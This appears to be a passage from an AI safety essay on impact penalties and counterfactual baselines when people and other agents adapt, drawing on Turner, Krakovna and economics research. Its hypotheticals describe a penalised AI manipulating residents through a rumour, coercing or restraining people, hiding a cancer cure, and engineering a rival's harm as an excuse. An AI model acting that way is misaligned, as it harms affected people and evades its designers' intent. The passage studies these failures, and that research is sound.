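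The opposite mix is just as bad. Suppose the designer trains the AI in a simulator where the rival always sells 1/3, but sets the baseline at 1/2, the price when the rival adapts. The simulated price is 2/3 − q, so the measured impact is the distance between q and 1/6. An idle AI again has a measured impact of 1/6, and an AI that sells 1/6 has a measured impact of zero.

A designer can catch both mistakes by checking that an idle AI has an impact of zero. The fixed-action counterfactual passes this test as long as the designer updates the rival's action along with the AI's. When the AI is idle, the rival actually sells 1/2, so holding that action fixed gives the same price in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

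### How large the gap is in economic studies

Economists face the same choice when they estimate a policy's effects. A partial-equilibrium estimate holds prices and wages fixed while the people the policy targets respond to it. A general-equilibrium estimate also lets prices and wages adjust to everybody's responses. *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) compares the two for a tax-funded cut of $500 a year in college tuition, using a simulated economy that resembles the United States in the mid-1980s.

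With wages fixed, a college subsidy raises enrolment by 5.3%. When wages can adjust, it raises enrolment by 0.46%, less than a tenth as much. More graduates compete for graduate jobs, which lowers the extra pay from a degree, so many of the people the subsidy would have attracted no longer find college worthwhile. The gap remained large when Heckman and colleagues changed their assumptions, for example by letting tuition costs rise with enrolment.

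The simulated effect on enrolment also depends heavily on what students expect. If they foresee the fall in graduate pay, the effect is very small even in the short run, but if they assume that today's pay will last, the short-run effect is much closer to the 5.3% figure. The first case resembles re-optimising in advance, and the second resembles re-optimising only after noticing the change.

Heckman and colleagues also simulated a $5,000 subsidy, large enough to make the effects on different groups visible. With wages fixed, it would draw 23.6% of the population into college. When wages adjust, it draws in 2.5% and leads another 0.3% to give up college, a group the fixed-wage calculation misses entirely. People who skip college either way, more than half of the population, earn about $9,500 more over their lifetimes before the extra tax, because workers without degrees have become scarcer.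 The tax offsets this entire gain. An impact measure that held wages fixed would record no effect on these people's pay.

Holding wages fixed or letting them adjust hardly matters when measuring the effect of one person going to college, because one more graduate doesn't change wages. The choice can reverse the sign of the effect under an extreme policy, such as sending everyone to college. With wages fixed, the simulated high-school graduates would earn roughly 30% more if they had gone to college. If the whole population went and wages adjusted, the same people would earn about 70% less than they do now. The economy has never experienced anything close to that scenario, so the direction of the second estimate is more trustworthy than its size.

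More recent work has found smaller gaps, but still large enough to change a decision. Munro, Kuang and Wager (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, split the effect of a policy into a direct part, with prices held where they are, and an indirect part that runs through prices. For a single good, the indirect part is a product of three things:

indirect effect = extra demand × price rise per unit of extra demand × change in outcome per unit of price

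One simulation is based on a programme in the Philippines that gave cash to poor families. The families bought more eggs, which helped their children grow. But egg prices rose in remote villages, and other children ate fewer eggs. In the simulation, the direct effect on a standard score of height for age is 0.317 and the indirect effect is −0.132. The total is 0.185, so the direct effect alone overstates the benefit by about 70%.

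Munro and colleagues also show that an ordinary randomised trial within one market measures only the direct effect. Families face the same higher price whether or not they get the cash, so the price rise cancels out of the comparison. The same would happen if a company measured its AI's impact by comparing customers who had access to it with customers in the same market who didn't. To estimate the indirect effect from a single market, Munro and colleagues add small random discounts and surcharges to the trial and observe how people respond.

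Such effects can arise even when people don't change their policies. Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, studied school admissions in Chile, where families rank schools and a central algorithm assigns the places. Some families had received government information about school quality. If we ignore how one family's choices affect another's chances, giving everyone this information appears to raise low-income families' access to good schools by nearly 1.5 percentage points. When we account for the algorithm reassigning the places, the gain is 0.5 points, because good schools have limited places and are harder to get into when more families apply.

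Munro assumes that whether one family receives the information doesn't affect how another family ranks schools. This is reasonable because the admissions system is strategy-proof, meaning no family can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others do. An honest ranking is therefore a best response both before and after the change. Families submit the same rankings in the fixed-policy and re-optimising counterfactuals, so the whole difference between 1.5 and 0.5 comes from letting the admission cutoffs move. A designer working with such a system could skip the hard problem of predicting how people would re-optimise, but would still have to rerun the algorithm.

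In other markets, a policy can appear to help under one kind of estimate but not the other. Minton and Mulligan (2024) show in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* that standard estimates can differ from the effect of treating a whole market in both direction and size. Park (2026) gives formulas in *Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium* that make it easy to construct such a case. The policy is a discount coupon for one good, such as healthy food, whose price rises with demand.

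Suppose two groups of consumers each spend half their income on the good, and one group has nine times the income of the other. Supply grows by only 0.25% for each 1% rise in price. If only the richer group gets a 20% coupon and the price stays fixed, Park's measure of total welfare, which adds up the two groups' utilities with equal weight, rises by 0.11. Once the price adjusts, the measure is 0.05 lower than it was without the coupon, because the poorer group pays the higher price without a discount. If both groups get the coupon, both gain, but the price they pay after the discount falls by only about 4% because the rise in the market price absorbs most of the discount.

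### Separating the part that runs through other people

So far each comparison has produced two totals. When people and an AI take turns over many steps, we may also want to know how much of one action's effect came through the other agents' reactions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to measure this. Its main example is a simulated hospital patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician either accepts it or substitutes another.

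Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. A simulation suggests that treatment E would probably have saved the patient. E may have been the better medicine, or it may merely have prompted the clinician to step in with something else. To separate these possibilities, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone reacts as they normally would.
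2. The AI recommends C, and everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI recommends C and repeats its actual later recommendations, but the clinician does what she would have done in the world where it recommended E.

The clinician-specific effect is the patient's chance of survival in the third world minus the chance in the second. Measuring it takes more than two worlds. An older method, called path-specific effects, has the clinician react to an AI whose later recommendations are already fixed. One version of this method gives an effect of zero for a clinician who ignores the AI's advice and responds only to the patient's condition, even though the AI's first treatment may have altered that condition. Another version avoids this problem but can give a positive effect for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

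In the experiment, a number between 0 and 1 represents how much the clinician trusts the AI. Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 100 failed treatments for each level of trust and found 9,197 single actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's actions among these had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so most of their benefit would have come through what the clinician did next. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything, while the path-specific measure stayed above zero. Because the experiment kept only actions with very large effects, the 40% figure doesn't show how often an ordinary action works through other people.

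The method also needs an assumption about luck. A simulator can give the odds of each outcome, but it can't show whether a patient who died under one treatment would have been lucky or unlucky under another. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that outcomes have a fixed order and that increasing the hidden luck never moves an outcome down that order. In a second test environment, where they knew the true model, using the wrong order sometimes caused large errors. In the sepsis simulation, the results changed little when they tried other orders.

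In the firewood market, we can get the total effect of an action by adding the effect with other agents frozen to the effect that runs through them. Suppose the rival watches the AI's sales and the AI stops selling its 1/3. With the rival frozen, the price rises by 1/3. If only the rival changes, selling 1/2 while the AI still sells 1/3, the price falls by 1/6. The sum is a rise of 1/6, which is the correct total.

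For the joint project, adding the separate losses from the AI idling and the partner stopping overstates the total loss. Output falls by 0.7 if the AI idles while the partner keeps working, and by 1 if the partner stops while the AI keeps working. These losses add up to 1.7, but the whole project is worth only 1. The sum counts some of the loss twice because the AI's work and the partner's effort are worth more together than apart.

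Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula that always adds up:

total effect = effect through the agents − reverse effect through the state

To find the reverse effect, we start in the world where the AI idles and the partner has stopped, then put the AI back to work while the partner stays stopped. Output remains 0, so the reverse effect is zero and the total is −1 − 0 = −1. The order matters because the AI's work adds 0.7 to output when the partner is working and nothing when the partner has stopped.

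In one sepsis case, the patient would have had an 82% chance of successful treatment if the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. About 0.37 of that 0.82 comes from the override's effect on later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and about 0.45 from its effect on the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the 0.37 between the clinician and the AI.

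The other experiment shows that an agent can react without contributing to the measured effect. A language model directs two simulated robots that deliver coloured objects across a grid, and the experimenters force one robot to pick up a green object instead of the pink one it was told to fetch. The language model reacts by sending that robot to a different destination, but this contributes nothing to the measured effect because an instruction cannot change the grid by itself. The second robot also contributes nothing, because it carries on as before. The agents' part of the effect comes entirely from the first robot, which picked up the wrong object and then took a different route.

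Both methods keep every agent's policy fixed. Their total effect is the fixed-policy figure, and the effect with all later actions frozen is the fixed-action figure. The simulated clinician reacts to each new recommendation, but her level of trust stays constant. If the AI began recommending different treatments every day, a real clinician might start to override it more often, just as the students in the tuition study changed their plans when graduate pay fell. Neither method would count that change as part of the AI's effect.

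## What goes wrong when other people are held fixed?

A designer may hold people fixed on purpose, so that any difference between the two worlds comes from the AI. *MAGIC* (2026), a method for training teams of AI agents, does this to measure how much one agent's action affects its teammates. It keeps the situation and the teammates' current actions the same, replaces the agent's action with several alternatives, and uses a learned model to predict what happens to the teammates in each case. The more these predictions differ, the larger the measured effect of the original action.

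*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar comparison to assign credit. A model called the Thinker works on a problem, and a model called the Solver uses its output to write an answer. The method measures the Thinker's contribution by having the Solver also answer without that output. If the pair scores 1 and the Solver alone scores 0.7, the Thinker gets a credit of 0.3. The solo score doesn't depend on anything the Thinker did, so subtracting it doesn't bias the Thinker's training and can make the training signal less noisy. A Solver that had practised working alone might score higher than 0.7, but the method doesn't need to estimate that score.

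Guesses of that kind are hard to avoid once people can adapt. Hammond and colleagues note that a causal model of a game needs essentially the same assumptions as any other causal model, unless the modeller wants to represent how agents choose their policies. The modeller must then also assume something about how the agents make decisions, and could pick whichever assumption is convenient. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes pricing the side effects of AI agents' actions much as an insurer would, guards against a similar abuse. A contract specifies in advance what "doing nothing" means in each situation, so the operator can't wait to see the charge and then choose the default that makes it smallest. An operator who could choose the assumption about how the neighbours would have adapted could lower the charge in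 the same way.

There is also a moral argument against penalising an AI for other people's choices. If an AI publishes a weather forecast and a farmer sells her herd because of it, the sale was her decision. Penalising the AI for the sale ignores her agency.

### Three ways to compare with an idle AI

In a 2018 Alignment Forum post on clinginess, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner tries to build respect for other people's choices into the impact penalty. Turner had earlier proposed "whitelisting", which penalises every change not on a list of permitted ones. An AI under such a penalty also has a reason to stop people from making unlisted changes.

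In Turner's stochastic game between an AI and a human, the human can stand for everyone else. On each turn, both players choose an action, with doing nothing always an option, and each can see what the other did on earlier turns. Turner assumes that the AI can identify every relevant agent, predict them perfectly, and list all the side effects of any pair of policies. The list effects(x, y) contains the side effects when the AI follows policy x and the human follows policy y. The problem is to identify which of these effects the AI is responsible for.

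In a game with a single turn, the obvious comparison works:

effects(π_A, π_H) − effects(π₀, π_H)

Subtracting what would have happened with the AI idle removes every effect that would have occurred anyway. Turner's example is an AI with two buttons, one of which destroys a city for a tiny gain while the other does nothing. The human has no time to react, so the AI caused all the effects that remain after the subtraction.

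With more turns, the human can react. Suppose the AI presses a button that floods a cellar, and the human sees this and presses another that cuts the power. If the AI had done nothing, the human would have left the power on, so the fixed-policy counterfactual counts both the flood and the power cut as the AI's impact. Turner calls this comparison naive because it ignores the human's right to change their mind in response to the AI.

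Turner's next version has the human act as if the AI had carried out its plan, while the AI in fact does nothing:

effects(π_A, π_H) − effects(π₀, a_H)

This is the fixed-action counterfactual, where a_H is again the human's actual actions. The human cuts the power in both worlds, so the AI is penalised only for the flood. Turner proposes this version for games where no player's action changes which later actions are possible or what effects those actions have.

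Holding the human's actions fixed fails when the same action has different effects in the two worlds. Suppose the AI pushes a vase within the human's reach, and the human decides to break it. In the comparison world, the human makes the same swing but misses, because the AI never pushed the vase within reach. The vase is broken in one world and intact in the other, so the AI is penalised for the human's decision, which this method was meant to prevent.

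Turner's repair is to compare one turn at a time. Let Aₜ be the AI's plan followed for t turns and then abandoned, and let Hₜ be the human's actual moves, also cut off after turn t. For each turn we compute

effects(Aₜ, Hₜ) − effects(Aₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

Suppose the AI pushes the vase on turn 1 and the human breaks it on turn 2. The comparison for turn 1 stops before the human acts, so the vase is intact in both worlds and only its position differs. In the comparison for turn 2, the AI has already pushed the vase in both worlds and the human breaks it in both, so the impact measure never penalises the AI for the breakage.

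Turner points out a remaining flaw. An AI that pushes a vase off a table, sure that it can catch it, would be penalised for a broken vase, because the comparison interrupts the plan before the catch. Turner therefore counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same time step, when the AI carries out its whole plan. This strict matching also prevents the AI from causing some other disaster and excusing it because an asteroid was going to hit the Earth anyway. The number of simulations grows with the number of turns but not with the number of people.

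Comparing one step at a time has remained popular. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline because it avoids penalising the same action repeatedly and guarantees that an idle AI incurs no penalty. Neither reason determines how to model people's behaviour after the AI's latest action. In Turner's calculation, the human stops acting at that point. In the rollouts that Krakovna and colleagues use, the AI idles but the rest of the world carries on, including any people in it. If the human is certain to break any vase within reach, the AI would be penalised for a broken vase if it pushed one there.

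### Restraining people or using them

Turner concludes that the choice of comparison is a trade-off. An AI held responsible for everything people do in response to it has a reason to restrain them. If it is held responsible for none of their responses, it can get people to cause the damage instead, which Turner later called scapegoating.

Suppose an AI has to survey a river and publish a flood map. An accurate map earns it 10 points, and residents who read the map will raise their garden walls. An old mill blocks part of the survey, so the AI would earn 12 points if the mill were gone. In the table, the AI loses one point for each unit of effect.

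| What the AI does | Reward | Its own effects | Residents' effects | Total if it answers for both | Total if it answers only for its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the map | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Publishes the map and gets building permits blocked | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Demolishes the mill, then publishes | 12 | 21 | 6 | −15 | −9 |
| Spreads a rumour that makes residents demolish the mill, then publishes | 12 | 2 | 26 | −16 | 10 |

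The designer wants the AI to publish the map and leave everyone alone, but neither rule leads to that. An AI held responsible for both kinds of effect does best by blocking the permits, while one held responsible only for its own effects does best by spreading the rumour.

A threat would work as well as a rumour. Turner notes that even an AI with no physical access to people could threaten them with something terrible unless they carried out its plan, and that one with access could coerce them more directly. Holding the AI responsible for coerced acts but not free ones would require distinguishing someone who breaks a vase at gunpoint from someone who breaks one "for some reason" after the AI has acted. Turner sees no way to do this except by judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and impact penalties are supposed to work without such judgements.

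Turner's example of a forest fire shows how gradual the change is. Someone can light the fire, talk another person into lighting it, incite them without meaning to, start a complicated chain of events that ends with them lighting it, or cause it through a tiny disturbance. A person who could foresee all the consequences would be choosing the fire in every case. Turner suspected that any better formula would need either players who know different things at each step or something like the Shapley value, which divides credit among contributors.

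### Krakovna's replies

Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability paper, replied in the comments. She agreed that the step-by-step version encourages manipulation and that this could be very bad. But she doubted that penalising the AI for people's reactions would lead it to restrain them, because restraining people is itself a large effect. She thought such a penalty might instead teach the AI to avoid undue influence.

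If blocking the permits in the flood map example counted as 8 units of effect instead of 2, that option would total 1, and an AI held responsible for both kinds of effect would do best by publishing the map and leaving residents alone. The rumour is already its worst option, at −16. Her argument therefore needs restraining people to count as a large enough effect, in which case holding the AI responsible for their reactions gives the result we want.

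It is hard to make restraint count for that much. Nobody raises a wall in the idle world, because there is no map, and nobody raises one if the AI publishes the map and then has the permits blocked. Judged by the walls alone, blocking the permits only undoes a change. Krakovna's reply is stronger for things people would have done anyway, such as eating the sushi on the conveyor belt, because stopping those moves the world away from the baseline. It is weaker for reactions that the AI provoked, which are the ones Turner was worried about.

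Another commenter imagined an AI that has to find a cure for cancer with as few side effects as possible. It finds the cure but keeps it secret, because telling anyone would lead to many people being cured. Turner agreed that this could happen, but thought less benign failures were more likely.

Turner replied to Krakovna that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without also giving the AI a strong incentive to offset. He suggested penalising any departure from the exact sequence of changes expected in the idle world, but conceded that this would lock people into one history. Krakovna returned to the asteroid example, in which the AI deflects the asteroid and everyone survives. In the idle world the asteroid kills everyone, so anything people do after the rescue counts as a departure, and the AI has a reason to undo the rescue.

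She suggested that, at least for penalties that cover reversible effects, the real trade-off might instead be between the step-by-step comparison, which avoids offsetting but allows manipulation, and the naive comparison, which discourages manipulation but can lead to offsetting. She wondered whether some combination could avoid both problems, but didn't propose one.

In a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues favour comparing with the starting state. They return to the example of the open door and the vase, where the stepwise baseline gives the AI no incentive to close the door once it is open. If impact is measured from the start, closing the door saves the vase and avoids the penalty. Similarly, if a vase were within a person's reach, only the comparison with the start would give the AI a reason to move it back, but that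 comparison would also give it a reason to hold the person's arm.

The 2020 paper also gives a formal test for interference, which sets the task reward to zero, leaves the penalty in place, and checks whether idling is still the AI's best policy from the initial state. If some other policy does better, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere. The test would detect an AI that takes food away from a customer to keep its own options open, but not the AI that blocks building permits. With no reward for the map, that AI would idle and incur no penalty, since it has a reason to restrain the residents only once it has a reason to publish.

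### Threats that nobody would carry out

A fixed policy includes what a person would do in situations that never come up, so it can contain threats and promises made only to influence others. The housemate's threat to leave the bin full is an example. In *Award ceremony speech*, Mäler credits the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 economics prize, with the idea of perfection, which excludes such empty threats and promises.

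An empty threat could work on an AI with an impact penalty, as in the following example. The AI schedules a crew, led by a contractor, on a building site. If the AI idles for a week, the contractor can stay and get 80% of the week's work done, which earns him 3, or walk out, which leaves the work at 0% and earns him 1. Instead of idling, the AI can run the full schedule or send the crew to the contractor's private job for most of the week. It earns points for keeping the crew busy and loses one point for every 10 percentage points by which the site's progress differs from the baseline.

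The contractor announces that he will follow any schedule but will walk out if the AI idles. A designer who uses the fixed-policy counterfactual assumes he would walk out, and sets the baseline at 0%. If the designer instead requires subgame perfection, the baseline is 80%, because the contractor would lose 2 by leaving and so would stay.

| What the AI does | Work done on site | Contractor earns | AI's reward | AI's total, baseline 0% | AI's total, baseline 80% |
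|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the full schedule | 100% | 4 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Sends the crew to the private job | 10% | 9 | 5 | 4 | −2 |

An idle AI gets no reward and no penalty, so its total is 0. With the baseline at 80%, the AI runs the full schedule. With the baseline at 0%, a nearly abandoned site counts as a small impact and a finished one as a huge impact, so the AI sends the crew to the private job. The contractor's threat to walk out if the AI idles raises his earnings from 4 to 9. He loses nothing by making it, because the AI never idles and he never has to walk out.

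The contractor changed only what happens if the AI idles. He left its reward, its penalty weight and the definition of idling alone, so a contract that fixed the meaning of "doing nothing" in advance wouldn't have stopped him. Anyone whose behaviour is part of the baseline can do the same. A person who wants the AI to leave something alone can promise to look after it if the AI idles, and a person who wants the AI to be free to damage something can threaten to damage it themselves if the AI idles. The fixed-action counterfactual leaves out the contractor's threat because he never actually walks out, but it brings back the vase problem.

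Ordinary observation won't expose the bluff, because the AI is never idle. The designer could test the threat by idling the AI for an occasional week. The contractor would then have to stay and reveal that he was bluffing, or walk out and lose 2. He would stay if the game lasted only a week, but he might well walk out if it lasted a year. If one walkout convinced the designer that the threat was real, the contractor would earn an extra 5 in every later week that the AI sent the crew to his private job.

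Whether a modeller can discard a threat also depends on how they draw the game. In the earlier job market example, subgame perfection couldn't rule out the firm's policy of rejecting unexpected graduates, because the firm's decision didn't begin a smaller game. Hammond and colleagues change the example so that the firm cares only whether a worker has a degree, not whether the worker is hard-working. A standard game tree still contains no smaller game. But a causal diagram shows that whether the worker is hard-working no longer matters to the firm, so the modeller can solve the firm's decision separately and discard any policy against the firm's interests.

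To discard the contractor's threat, the designer also has to know what the contractor stands to gain or lose. If a better-paid job is waiting for him, he really would leave when the AI idles, and 0% is the right baseline. The designer hoped to avoid needing this information by holding the contractor's policy fixed, but can't tell without it whether he would actually leave.

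## What goes wrong when other people are allowed to re-optimise?

The case for letting people re-optimise is that they will do it anyway. If an AI that has cleared snow from a road for years stops for good, the people along the road will buy a plough, hire someone or move away, so a forecast that assumes they will keep last winter's plans will be wrong.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this point about the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. The models used relationships from past data, such as how unemployment moved with inflation, as if they would still hold after a change of policy. Lucas argued that they wouldn't, because the relationships came from decisions that people had made to suit the old policy.

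Suppose, with all figures in per cent, that

unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose unemployment is usually 5% and inflation is usually 2%, so people expect 2% inflation. In the occasional year when inflation reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. A government notices this and promises 4% inflation every year. Workers and firms now expect 4% and build it into wages, so unemployment returns to 5%. The old data were accurate, but they only showed what happens when inflation is higher than people expect.

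An idle AI can also surprise other agents. If the plough sits idle for one morning, the neighbours' existing policies predict well what they will do. But holding their policies fixed is hardest to defend under the initial inaction baseline, where the AI may have been idle for years.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and can do, and derive their behaviour from that. The usual objection is that this makes a designer guess at wants and options that nobody has measured. Holding people's policies fixed also relies on a guess, that they will never change their minds, and over several years that guess is usually worse.

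### A baseline made of several worlds

Suppose an AI dries the harvest for two farmers and saves 90% of the grain. If it idles, the farmers could buy a dryer together, which is worth the money only if both contribute. They would save 80% of the grain with the dryer and 20% without it. Each farmer does best by contributing if the other does and by keeping the money if the other doesn't, so buying the dryer and not buying it are both equilibria. The AI's impact is either 10 or 70 percentage points, depending on which equilibrium the farmers would reach.

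The method of Hammond and colleagues lets a designer check whether something holds in every equilibrium, and the AI does save grain in both of these. But whether its impact is below 30 depends on which equilibrium the farmers would reach. Neither obvious way of choosing a single number works well, because the farmers might never reach the worst case, and the average, 40, isn't the impact in either equilibrium.

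The best reply is that people have reasons for settling on one equilibrium rather than another. If the farmers shared a dryer before the AI arrived and still have it, they will probably go back to sharing it. Past practice is less helpful for predicting what farmers will do if they have never brought in a harvest without the AI. In that case, a designer could ask them to agree on a fallback plan, which would settle the baseline and also be useful if the AI broke down.

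### People who respond imperfectly

People don't always find their best response. Quantal-response models assume that they choose better options more often, but not every time. If option i is worth uᵢ to someone, the chance of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ)

The number λ describes how sensitive people are to the difference in points between their options. At zero they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach a best response. The housemate earns 2 points by emptying a full bin and 0 by leaving it, so with λ = 1 she empties it with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. A robot that always empties the bin therefore raises the chance of an empty bin by about 0.12. If the housemate were perfectly rational, she would always empty the bin herself, and the robot's impact would be zero.

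Level-k models instead limit how many steps ahead people reason. A level-0 person does something simple, such as carrying on as before. A level-1 person best-responds to level-0 people, a level-2 person to level-1 people, and so on.

We can try this in the firewood market by adding a second rival. In equilibrium the AI and both rivals sell 1/4 each, and the price is 1/4. If the AI idles, each rival's best response is to sell half of what the other leaves.

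| How both rivals reason | Each sells | Price | AI's impact on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Level 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 5/16 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Full equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

At level 1, each rival acts to fill the gap left by the AI, assuming the other won't respond. Together they replace all of the AI's wood, so its measured impact is zero. At level 2, each rival expects the other to respond this way, and the measured impact is no longer zero.

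A designer who can choose λ or the level can therefore choose the measured impact. In defence of these models, the simpler conventions also assume values for these parameters, but implicitly. Perfect re-optimising sets λ to infinity, and fixed actions put everyone at level 0. Data on how people coped with past interruptions could narrow the range of plausible values. Even then, Lucas's point applies to λ, because people who have relied on an AI for years may be out of practice and make more mistakes.

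### When the makers try again

An AI's builders are the people most likely to respond if it stays idle. If they give up on the design and switch on an adjusted version, as Turner expected, the scenario in which the first AI does nothing contains a second AI. If the second AI also has an impact penalty, it runs the same calculation and predicts that its own builders would respond to its inaction by trying a third version. It isn't clear where this chain of predictions ends.

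Suppose, in an example that is not Turner's, that a design forbids the AI to move the world more than 1 unit from the baseline, and the AI always moves it as far as allowed. If the makers would give up after this attempt, the baseline is 0 and the AI moves the world by 1. If they would try once more, the next AI would move the world by 1, so the baseline is 1 and the present AI can move it by 2. If they would make nine more attempts, the present AI can move the world by 10 and still count as low-impact. If they would retry the same design forever, the distance x that the AI moves the world would have to satisfy x = x + 1, which has no solution.

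A penalty that subtracts points has a different problem. Suppose the AI earns 10x − x²/2 points for moving the world by x, and loses 4 points for each unit between x and the baseline. With a baseline of 0, it stops at 6, because moving further would earn less than 4 points per unit. But if every successor would go to 9, the baseline is 9 and the AI does best by going to 9 too. The same is true of any distance from 6 to 10. If every successor would choose it, the AI does best by choosing it as well, so the penalty no longer determines what the AI does.

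Turner suspected that the chain would end with the makers trying an entirely different kind of AI, and thought that the step-by-step comparison avoided this problem, which it mostly does. In that comparison the AI stops in both worlds, just one action later in one than in the other. If the makers would try again in one world, they would probably try again in the other, so the replacement's effects cancel out. With the initial inaction baseline, the simplest fix is to assume that nobody builds a successor but that people otherwise adapt as they like. The idle world is then well defined, though it is no longer a forecast of what would happen.

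### Harm that someone else would have done

Suppose an AI that runs a timber company can cut down an old wood. If it doesn't, a rival company will do so the same week. If we let the rival respond when we measure the AI's impact, the wood is gone whether or not the AI cuts it down, so the AI's measured impact on the wood is zero. We can call this the replaceability excuse.

Zero is correct as a forecast, because switching the AI off wouldn't save the wood. But the AI's impact is close to zero only if the rival would have done nearly the same damage at nearly the same time. If the wood is worth 100 and the rival would fell it with a probability of 0.9, the expected loss due to the AI is 10. If the rival would have waited a year, the AI has deprived everyone of the wood for that year.

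An AI might try to improve its excuse by making the rival more likely to act. Suppose the rival would fell the wood with a probability of only 0.3, so the AI's expected impact from felling it is 70. The AI sends the rival a map and a price list, which raises the probability to 0.95, and then fells the wood first. A stepwise baseline compares outcomes from the point after the map was sent, so felling now adds only 5. If the designer left the rival's reaction out when measuring the effect of sending the map, that step added almost nothing and the trick works. Letting the rival react in the worlds with and without the map closes this loophole, because sending the map then adds 65 and the total is still 70.

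The excuse that a rival would have felled the wood anyway does more damage in a penalty meant to restrain an AI whose judgement we don't trust than it does in a forecast. A forecast tells us whether idling would help, but a penalty also affects what the AI has a reason to do. Another company's willingness to fell a wood doesn't justify building an AI that can fell it without penalty. If the rival is an AI with the same penalty, each can point to the other, and neither is penalised for the loss of the wood. (How to divide the loss between them is a separate problem.)

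A designer can compute both figures. The re-optimised figure is the right one for deciding whether to deploy the AI. For the penalty, the designer can hold the rival to what it actually did, which was nothing, so that the AI receives the full penalty of 100. The same rule fully penalises the robot for emptying a bin that the housemate would have emptied, but the penalty for a bin is very small.

### What it costs to learn how people respond

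Where theory can't predict how people will respond, an AI could try different actions and observe the responses. Researchers in online learning, the study of repeated decisions with feedback, judge a learner by its regret, the gap between how it did and how it would have done by repeating the best single action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the standard measure, external regret, holds the other side's moves fixed. Their alternative, policy regret, accounts for how the other side would have reacted to the repeated action.

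If the learner has taken actions X₁ to Xₜ by round t, and fₜ is its loss in that round, then over T rounds

external regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)
policy regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

If the learner acts at random, both measures use expected losses. In the external version, the learner is imagined to play y, but the opponent still responds to the learner's real history.

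The two fishers can show how much this matters. Nobody patrols the lake now, and an AI steers one of the boats. The payoffs are as before, but daily: 3 each if both keep to the quota, 1 each if both overfish, and 4 against 0 if only one does. The human fisher keeps to the quota on the first day and afterwards copies whatever the AI did the day before. Over 100 days:

| What the AI does every day | AI earns | Best single action, human's moves fixed | External regret | Best single action, human reacts | Policy regret |
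|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfishes | 103 | 103 | 0 | 300 | 197 |
| Keeps to the quota | 300 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 0 |

The AI should overfish if it is judged by external regret, although overfishing earns it about a third as much. Arora and colleagues observe that a learner can even score well by provoking its opponent. If it keeps repeating an action that makes the opponent punish every option equally, its losses mount, but so do those of every alternative. They write that such a learner is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

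Policy regret doesn't cover every kind of re-optimising. Its opponent follows a rule that is fixed in advance but can depend on everything the learner has done. Such a rule can represent a neighbour who buys a plough after a week without the AI, but not one who buys it because of an announcement.

In their first theorem, Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner, there is an opponent with unlimited memory against whom policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose the learner chooses some action in round one with positive probability p. The opponent sets the loss to 0 in that round. In every later round, the loss is 1 if the learner chose that action in round one and 0 if it didn't, whatever the learner does now. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while repeating a different action from the start would have led to no loss. External regret is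 still zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round. A customer who never returns after one bad visit is an opponent of this kind, because nothing the business learns later will bring her back.

Their other main theorem covers opponents who remember only the learner's last m actions before the present one. The learner divides time into blocks of τ rounds, repeats one action throughout each block, and learns only from the block's average loss. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent behaves as if the learner had always acted this way. If an ordinary learning method has an external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then with τ larger than m the block version has

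policy regret ≤ τ·R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ

For a learner choosing from a fixed list of actions, with the best block length, the total loss from not knowing people's responses over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) for external regret. The average loss per round therefore shrinks toward zero, but slowly.

The longer people's memories are, the longer the blocks have to be. Suppose an AI makes one decision a day for 1,000 days and loses at most 1 a day, and that R(J) is √J, a generous assumption. If people remember only yesterday, blocks of 10 days give a bound of 210. If they remember the past 30 days, blocks of 100 days give a bound of 716, which guarantees little when the worst possible loss is 1,000. A designer who wants to know how a village lives without its plough has the same problem, and has to leave the plough in its shed until people stop behaving as if it were coming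 back.

Better methods can't remove this problem. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds is unavoidable in the worst case, even when the opponent remembers only one round and the learner sees the loss from every action, including those it didn't take. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) considers a stricter standard than repeating the best single action, and describes games where no efficient method can meet that standard even though the opponent has limited memory.

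### How long do people need?

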